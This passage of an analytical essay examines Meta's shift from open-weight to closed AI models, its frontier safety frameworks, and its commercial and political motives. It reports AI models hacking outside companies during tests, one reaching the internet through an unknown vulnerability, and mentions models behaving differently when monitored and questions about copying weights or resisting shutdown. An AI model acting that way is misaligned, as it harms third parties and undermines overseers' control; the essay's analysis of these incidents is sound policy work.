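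This is the many-eyes argument with users in place of researchers, which makes it weaker. Wide adoption shows that people like the behavior they can see. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, includes scenarios in which a model behaves well when tested or monitored and differently otherwise, a failure that users would be slow to notice. The framework also treats loss of human control as about equally likely however a model is deployed, including inside the company, whereas the 2024 letter presented openness as a protection against it.

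### Attack and defence

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest on cybersecurity. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, argued in 2019 that better tools for finding software flaws may favour attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw. But a program contains a limited number of flaws, so defenders who search hard enough will eventually find nearly all of them. Zuckerberg's essay describes the same outcome, in which superintelligence makes most of the world's code "verifiably secure".

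In July 2026 one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Zuckerberg wrote that companies dealing with such incidents had used widely available open models to repair the weaknesses. The attacking model came from a closed developer, so restricting open weights would not have stopped it and might have slowed the repair.

The length of the transition is a problem. A large technology company can correct its software in hours, but a hospital or water utility may run old equipment that nobody has updated for years. The International AI Safety Report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Zuckerberg seems to have shared some of this concern, since he wanted the government to get new models early, which only works if the public doesn't have the weights yet.

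Zuckerberg's argument is much weaker for biology. A software fix can reach millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to manufacture and distribute, and people die in the meantime. He wrote that this risk called for extra humility, and noted that biological and chemical attacks have been rare even though people have had the means for decades. He wanted tighter controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. If harmful examples began to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could change or withdraw a closed model, but once it had published a model's weights, it could change only its next release.

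### Meta's rules for withholding a model

In 2023 and 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta might not release a dangerous model, but he did not say what would count as dangerous. Meta promised to be more specific when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, in May 2024. It published the resulting rules in February 2025 as its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025). The *Frontier AI Framework* starts from catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent and describes "threat scenarios", or ways somebody might cause them. One scenario is a small group with little skill making a known chemical or biological weapon. Meta then rates each model by how much it would help someone carry out these scenarios.

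The company replaced these rules on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous".

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one: continue only with safeguards that bring the risk within acceptable levels |
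| High | The model gives significant help towards a threat scenario: do not release, and work to reduce the risk | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario: deploy once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | No significant help: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

Meta's change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" altered less than the wording suggests, because the 2025 rules also let Meta release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate. The April 2026 version is looser about critical models, since it no longer has a plain instruction to stop development, but it is stricter in other respects. It adds loss of control to the earlier list of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and its cyber test is easier for a model to trigger. The 2025 test involved an attack on a fully patched corporate network with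 the best available security, which *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described as a very high bar. The 2026 test refers to the security that is typical for the kind of system under attack.

Both versions use the same three ratings for open and closed models, so the safeguards are decisive. Meta can make a high-risk model acceptable in its own app by screening requests, watching for suspicious accounts and banning users. Very little of that protection remains once someone downloads the model, so a safeguard that is good enough for a closed release may be nearly useless for an open one. To account for this, the April framework requires Meta to check that safeguards suit the way it releases a model, and to update its published risk report when a closed model becomes open.

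### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta immediately applied these rules to Muse Spark. According to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the high-risk level before Meta added safeguards. With several layers of protection in place, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use inside Meta AI. For a variant of the model, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* could not rule out high risk without safeguards, but rated the risk "moderate or lower" with them for a chat service within Meta AI.

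These findings are hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's comparison to a search engine. The framework makes a similar comparison, because it covers only catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. In April 2026, Meta's own testers thought the unprotected model could probably contribute substantially to such a catastrophe.

The safety findings also gave Meta a strong reason to keep Muse Spark closed, in line with Zuckerberg's July 2025 warning. But he did not mention them when an analyst asked about open source a year later. They may have played no part in the decision, or he may not have wanted to tell investors that Meta's new model might help somebody make a weapon.

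Six months after that finding, Meta published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta said that it had given the open model extra safety training, that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and that the model met the release thresholds in its rules, which by October it was calling the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement contained no safety scores. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so the weights were available before the full report.

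Extra training can make a model refuse dangerous requests more often, which helps against a careless or impulsive user. For an open release, it matters more how much the model could help a determined person who had altered it, and Meta did not address that in the announcement. Some protections might survive such changes. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported that a small model was much harder to retrain for dangerous biology when they had removed the relevant material from its data before training it. Meta described its additional work on Muse Spark Open as post-training, which comes after a model has learned from its initial training data.

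Meta could reasonably reply that the release added little danger, because people could already download Chinese models that Lambert ranked above it. This is the search-engine comparison with a more capable baseline. The argument is fair for any single model, but every developer can use it, and each release then raises the baseline for the next. It also can't justify opening Muse Wonder, which, according to Lambert, was ahead of every open model. Wang's security reason for keeping Wonder closed is therefore more convincing than a similar reason would have been for keeping Muse Spark 1.2 closed.

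The Trump administration had told developers that its voluntary pre-release safety testing would not cover open-weight models such as Llama, according to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. This is backwards, because mistakes with open-weight models are harder to correct than mistakes with closed ones.

### The hacking incident of August 2026

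On 5 August 2026, five days before Zuckerberg's essay, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Irregular, a firm Meta had hired to test the model's cyber abilities, had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. The model then exploited a weakness in an outside service. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems.

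Irregular said the cause was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that the model had not escaped from a secure environment or done anything sophisticated. Claims Journal likewise contrasted the incident with OpenAI's, in which an agent had used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that Meta was investigating and would publish its findings.

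Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester was less reassured. In a letter of 7 August, she asked Meta for a timeline of the incident, the instructions the model had received and complete transcripts of the test (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked who at Meta could approve running a model with reduced safeguards, and whether the company had tested for attempts to copy a model's weights or resist shutdown. She gave Meta until 7 September to answer.

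Keeping the model's weights private did not prevent this accident, and publishing them would not have prevented it either. Outsiders with the weights could have repeated the test and seen how often the model behaved this way. But most of what the senator asked for was in Meta's and Irregular's records, which do not come with the weights. In this case the public needed to know how the company had tested its model, and a company can disclose that whether its models are open or closed.

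The incident is more directly relevant to misuse. A model that attacked a real company without being told to could presumably also do so on instruction. Meta released the weights of the next version ten weeks later. Irregular's description suggests that the attack was fairly simple, which limits how much can be inferred from it. In the essay, Zuckerberg cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence for open models but did not mention the one involving Meta's own model.

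### What the board can decide

Under the April framework, either Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him, decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models and has a strong incentive to release them. Meta's board has only a general duty to oversee compliance.

The essay gave the independent directors power over safety criteria, which could correct the weakness in Wang's position if they have expert advice and the time to use it. Zuckerberg did not say whether they would review a model before its release or could stop one. A board also may not be neutral about openness. Platformer noted that in 2024 Marc Andreessen, a longtime Meta director, was among those warning that the US government was preparing to effectively outlaw open-source AI.

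When Meta published Muse Spark Open, it said that the model had met the framework's thresholds but did not mention the directors. If the directors reviewed a closed model late, they could still ask Meta to restrict it, but a review of an open model is useful only before Meta releases the weights.

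## Do other explanations fit Meta's conduct better than its own?

Meta said that openness would lower its costs, keep it independent of rivals and make AI safer. Those reasons apply equally to Muse Wonder, so they can't explain why Meta sells it after giving Llama away. Since 2023, outsiders have offered explanations based more on Meta's commercial and political interests.

### Making a rival's product cheap

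The oldest of these explanations comes from Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), by Joel Spolsky, a programmer who later helped create the question site Stack Overflow. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. A company therefore gains if its product's complements become commodities, which many competing suppliers sell at the lowest price they can sustain.

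Microsoft, for example, kept the right to license its operating system to computer makers other than IBM. The makers competed on price until they earned very little, so people bought more computers, and each computer needed Microsoft's software. Spolsky thought the same reasoning explained why large companies paid programmers to write free software. IBM was becoming a consulting business, so it wanted the software its consultants worked with to be cheap.

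Ben Thompson applied this reasoning to Llama in Stratechery's *Meta and Open*, published in April 2024. Meta earns its money by showing advertisements next to users' posts and videos, so it wants plenty of content and doesn't much care how people make it. AI makes content cheaper to make, and much of that content would end up on Facebook and Instagram. Thompson concluded that Meta didn't need the best models, as long as many models were available. But OpenAI needs to charge for its models, and a free model of similar quality limits what it can charge. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of Databricks, offered Goldman a more defensive version, in which Zuckerberg gave the technology away to keep one or two companies from controlling access to AI.

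Thompson used this argument in May 2023 to predict that Meta would open Llama 2, two months before it did, so it has better support than an explanation devised afterwards. If he is right, Llama's decline is also less of a failure. Zuckerberg wanted Llama to become the standard, and developers moved to Alibaba's Qwen instead, but Meta could be content with that if it only wanted models to be cheap.

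It is less clear that AI models are a complement to Meta's business. Thompson himself says that Meta competes for people's time. Meta benefits when people make videos with AI and post them on Instagram, but ChatGPT is a substitute for Instagram when they spend the evening talking to it, and cheaper models may lead more people to do that. Meta gains overall only if the extra posts are worth more to it than the lost time.

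### Opening while behind

*Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), an AFP story carried by The Star when Meta released Llama 3.1, also reported that doubters thought Meta had embraced open source because it "came late to the AI party" and wanted to disrupt the field with a powerful free model. A latecomer has few paying customers to lose, and a free model can attract developers who would never pay for the second-best product. Once the company catches up, it has more to sell, and open releases give its competitors more to copy.

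Other companies have also released weights when they were behind or withheld them when they were ahead. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept GPT-3 closed a year later, when it was well ahead. Elon Musk's xAI released the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024, while it was trailing. The Chinese laboratories that publish their main models also trail the American companies with the best closed models.

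Meta certainly wanted to catch up. In an October 2023 message, which a court unsealed in January 2025 in a copyright case over Llama, Ahmad Al-Dahle told a colleague that Meta's goal had to be GPT-4 and that it needed to learn to build frontier models and win the race. He did not say in that message that openness was the way to do it. But Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Goldman that Meta would probably have taken much longer to match its rivals if it had kept Llama closed, because thousands of developers were improving it. She probably gave those developers too much credit, since Meta had no routine way to merge their models into its own.

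### Closing what Meta can sell

After Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025, City AM's *Meta's Llama* called openness a "Trojan horse" and said a move towards commercialisation was inevitable. On this view, Meta gives models away until it has something to sell, then stops, because a company can charge more for a product that nobody else can supply.

Zuckerberg had given the opposite premise in July 2024, when he wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business model, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". Fortune (2025) quoted that line a year later alongside the usual commercial case against openness. By its July 2026 earnings call, Meta had a public API. According to Meta's transcript, Susan Li named "monetizing our competitive models through an API" as one of two additional revenue streams, along with subscriptions.

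Brian Nowak asked which of Meta's new businesses would grow soonest. Zuckerberg did not pick one, but he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence" than on selling computing power directly. When Doug Anmuth asked why Meta was both buying and selling computing power, Zuckerberg said it would be foolish to sell all of it for a short-term profit when Meta could multiply its value by building intelligence on top of it.

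That expectation gives Meta a reason to keep its best models closed, although Zuckerberg did not say so. Any company with enough machines can run an open model. If several do, they compete on price, and each earns roughly what it would from renting out the machines. Only the sole supplier of a model can keep charging extra for its intelligence. Meta could still earn money by running open models, as Zuckerberg said later on the call, but probably at a margin closer to the lower one.

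Prices in October 2026 are consistent with this. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-tracking site ModelIndex, lists Meta as the only supplier of Muse Wonder, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A day after Meta released Muse Spark Open, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output. A job with a million input and a million output tokens would cost $24 on Wonder and $5.50 on the open model. Some of the difference must come from Wonder's better performance and some from the higher cost of running a larger model, so Meta's margin can't be calculated from these prices.

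The five hosts were charging what Meta charged for its newer closed model, Muse Spark 1.3. Meta was also selling a "Contributor" version of that model for 10 and 20 cents. So the hosts were not undercutting Meta, and the open release had not yet forced it to cut its price. Competition may lower the hosts' prices later, though the licence requires larger hosts to have an agreement with Meta. Lambert says other developers of open models use similar clauses to set up revenue-sharing agreements. If Meta does too, it can earn money from an open model that other companies sell.

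TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, concluded from the launch of Muse Wonder that Meta no longer gave priority to open models. Its article *Meta推出新模型Muse Wonder，扎克伯格称跻身AI前沿* reports that Muse Wonder Full costs up to $200 a month. Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, so TMTPost was right about what Meta wanted to sell but dismissed its open models too soon.

### Winning political favour

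Openness may also have earned Meta goodwill in government. In *Case-in-Point*, a commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum argued that Meta's French AI staff, including LeCun, insisted on the term "open source" in 2023 as the company stepped up its lobbying in Brussels. The commenter did not think it was a coincidence that the EU's AI Act then included an exemption for open-source models.

The timing partly fits this explanation. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that exempted open-source components but not foundation models, the category that covered Llama. The December 2023 compromise exempted open general-purpose models from some documentation duties. But the French company Mistral and the French government also pressed for lighter rules, and the commenter had no evidence of what Meta contributed.

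Meta also had little to gain from the exemption. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The smaller Llama models were below the threshold but did not qualify because of the limit on users in their licence. Meta could have dropped that limit if it had badly wanted the exemption.

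Meta had more at stake in California. Senate Bill 1047, which the state's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Llama 3.1 was below the computing threshold, but Zuckerberg expected Llama 4 to use almost ten times as much computing power as Llama 3, which would have put it above. The original developer would also have kept some responsibility for modified copies, unless the changes cost more than $10 million. That would have been a heavier burden for a company that publishes weights, because it can't supervise the copies. Meta opposed the bill, arguing that it would discourage open releases, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

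In that dispute, openness exposed Meta to a legal risk but also gave it allies. Start-ups and university researchers who relied on free models could attract more sympathy for their objections to the bill than a company worth over a trillion dollars. But OpenAI opposed the bill too, so a company did not need open models to dislike it or lobby against it.

By 2026 critics were making a broader version of this argument. Jeremy Daly, who advises companies on using AI, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* (2026) that Meta gives up nothing today by making the promises in Zuckerberg's August essay, while the permits, tax treatment, training data and political goodwill it would get in return would benefit it immediately. He cited a tax exemption for Meta's Louisiana data centre, worth an estimated $3.3 billion. But that exemption is for building a data centre, and Meta would not lose it by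 keeping its models closed.

Companies can also support openness politically while keeping their best models closed, as Google and OpenAI do. PPC Land reported that both were among 77 firms, including Meta, that signed a letter in July 2026 that became part of a dispute over whether Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models. If a company can win political goodwill by signing letters and releasing a few smaller models, that goodwill is a weak reason to give away its most valuable model.

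### Testing the explanations on four decisions

For each decision, the table shows what an observer relying on each explanation would have expected beforehand. For Meta's own account, it uses only reasons Meta had given by then.

| Explanation | Llama 2, July 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Meta did* | *Opened it* | *Opened its best model* | *Kept it closed* | *Kept Wonder closed, opened Spark* |
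| Making a rival's product cheap | Open: right | Open: right | Open, since Meta still lived on advertising: wrong | Open both: half right |
| Opening while behind | Open: right | Close, since Llama had mostly caught up: wrong | Open, since Meta was behind again: wrong | Close Wonder, open Spark: right |
| Closing what Meta can sell | Open, but charge large resellers: right | Open, as long as Meta had no plan to sell it: right | Close, if Meta planned to sell it: probably right | Close Wonder, and open Spark only on terms that protect sales: right |
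| Winning political favour | Open to please Europe, though US senators objected: unclear | Open: right | Open, since the White House wanted American open models: wrong | Open both: half right |
| Meta's own account | Open: right | Open: right | Open, unless too large, too useful to competitors or too dangerous: mostly wrong | Open Spark, as promised; nothing definite about Wonder: right but vague |

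The table covers only four decisions and was filled in after their outcomes were known. Muse Spark is the most useful test, because most of the explanations predict that Meta would open both the 2023 and 2024 models, so those decisions do little to tell the explanations apart.

Meta earned about 98 percent of its revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. If it opens models because it earns its money elsewhere, it should have opened Muse Spark. Chinese laboratories had already made models cheap, so Meta no longer had to pay to do it. That could explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed, but not why it released Muse Spark Open six months later, when there were even more Chinese models to choose from.

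The idea that Meta opens models while it is behind fits the company's conduct less well than the idea's popularity suggests. By mid-2024, according to Goldman, the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks. Meta still released it and removed its ban on using Llama to train other companies' models, the opposite of what a company protecting its progress would do.

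In April 2026 Meta was behind its rivals again. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a Meta executive admitted Muse Spark had gaps compared with rival models and called it "an early data point on our trajectory". Muse Spark did lead on some tests. *Life After Llama*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in Meta's own tests it scored 74.8 percent on a web research test, against 73.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

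Perhaps a company closes its models when it expects to catch up soon, even before it does. This would explain Muse Spark, and Zuckerberg's caution in July 2025, when he was hiring a new team to reach the frontier. But it makes Llama 3.1 even harder to explain, because Zuckerberg wrote on the day of its release that he expected Llama to lead the industry the following year.

Seeking political favour also doesn't explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed while the White House was calling for open models. It better explains Muse Spark Open, which Meta released after Zuckerberg made requests to Washington, but it doesn't explain why Meta withheld Muse Wonder.

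Meta's own account explains its decision to keep Muse Spark closed only if the model met one of the conditions Zuckerberg had set for withholding a model. The most plausible one is that the model was too dangerous to release openly, but Zuckerberg gave investors a different reason, so this explanation relies on a motive he did not claim.

No clear case contradicts the explanation that Meta closes the models it can sell, but that is partly because the explanation is loosely worded. Meta could have sold access to Llama 3.1 in 2024, as OpenAI did with a comparable model, but chose not to. The explanation therefore works only if "can sell" means "plans to sell", and it doesn't explain why Meta's plans changed. Meta's spending is a likely reason. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $31.1 billion on capital projects and had $784 million of free cash flow left. API sales can't have brought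 in much by then, since all app revenue other than advertising came to $1 billion, and Li attributed the growth in that revenue mainly to WhatsApp messaging and subscriptions. If spending was the reason, Meta closed its models for revenue it expected later.

Spolsky's essay connects this explanation with the one about cheap complements. He mocked Sun Microsystems, which made computers, for promoting both free software and the Java language, which let programs run on anybody's hardware. He argued that Sun was turning software and hardware into commodities and would have nothing left to charge for. A company should instead make other companies' products cheap and protect its own. By that logic, Meta could give models away while it sold only advertising, but once it planned to sell models, giving away its best one would have undercut its own product.

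Together, these two explanations fit all four decisions better than any single explanation does. They are also close to the commercial limit on openness that Zuckerberg described to Patel in 2024, so the best-fitting explanation is partly Meta's own.

### How much was sincere?

City AM's phrase "Trojan horse" implies that Meta meant to deceive people, which is a stronger claim than that it followed its own interests. Zuckerberg's statements to investors count against it. Eight days after Meta released Llama 2, he told them that the company might not open everything, which it would have had good reason to keep quiet about if it were trying to deceive people. He was also frank about the commercial benefits, so critics who accuse him of acting in Meta's interest are often repeating what he had told shareholders.

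Meta was already sharing its infrastructure openly before it began competing with OpenAI. Facebook published its server designs in 2011. LeCun recalls that when he asked in 2013 whether the company would publish its AI research, Zuckerberg replied, "We already open-source our platform software and everything." At the time, Facebook had no language model to promote and no AI law to influence. More recently, on the day Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, Zuckerberg promised new open models, which arrived four months later.

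The August 2026 essay is harder to defend. PPC Land quotes Zuckerberg's warning that the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". Meta sells access to Wonder, so it is not quite keeping the model to itself. But a reader of the essay could reasonably have expected more, because Meta can change the terms or withdraw the model, and it will not say whether it will ever publish the weights.

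A company's motives can also be mixed because the people in it disagree, as Meta's executives did over Llama 2. Spolsky acknowledged that when Netscape gave away its browser's code, its managers might have gone along with programmers whose plan happened to suit the company. Meta could likewise have opened Llama because its researchers believed in openness, and continued because it made business sense.

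Public sources don't show when Meta decided to sell its models. It may have closed Muse Spark in order to sell it, or started selling because it already had a closed model that people wanted. Meta also hasn't said what it asked for privately in Brussels or Sacramento, or whether the hosts of Muse Spark Open pay it anything. Nobody can know whether Meta would have closed its next model if Llama 4 had succeeded.

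What Meta does if it falls behind again could partly settle which explanation fits. If it opens models to catch up, it should release the weights of its best one, but if it closes models it can sell, it should keep that one closed for as long as customers will pay for it.
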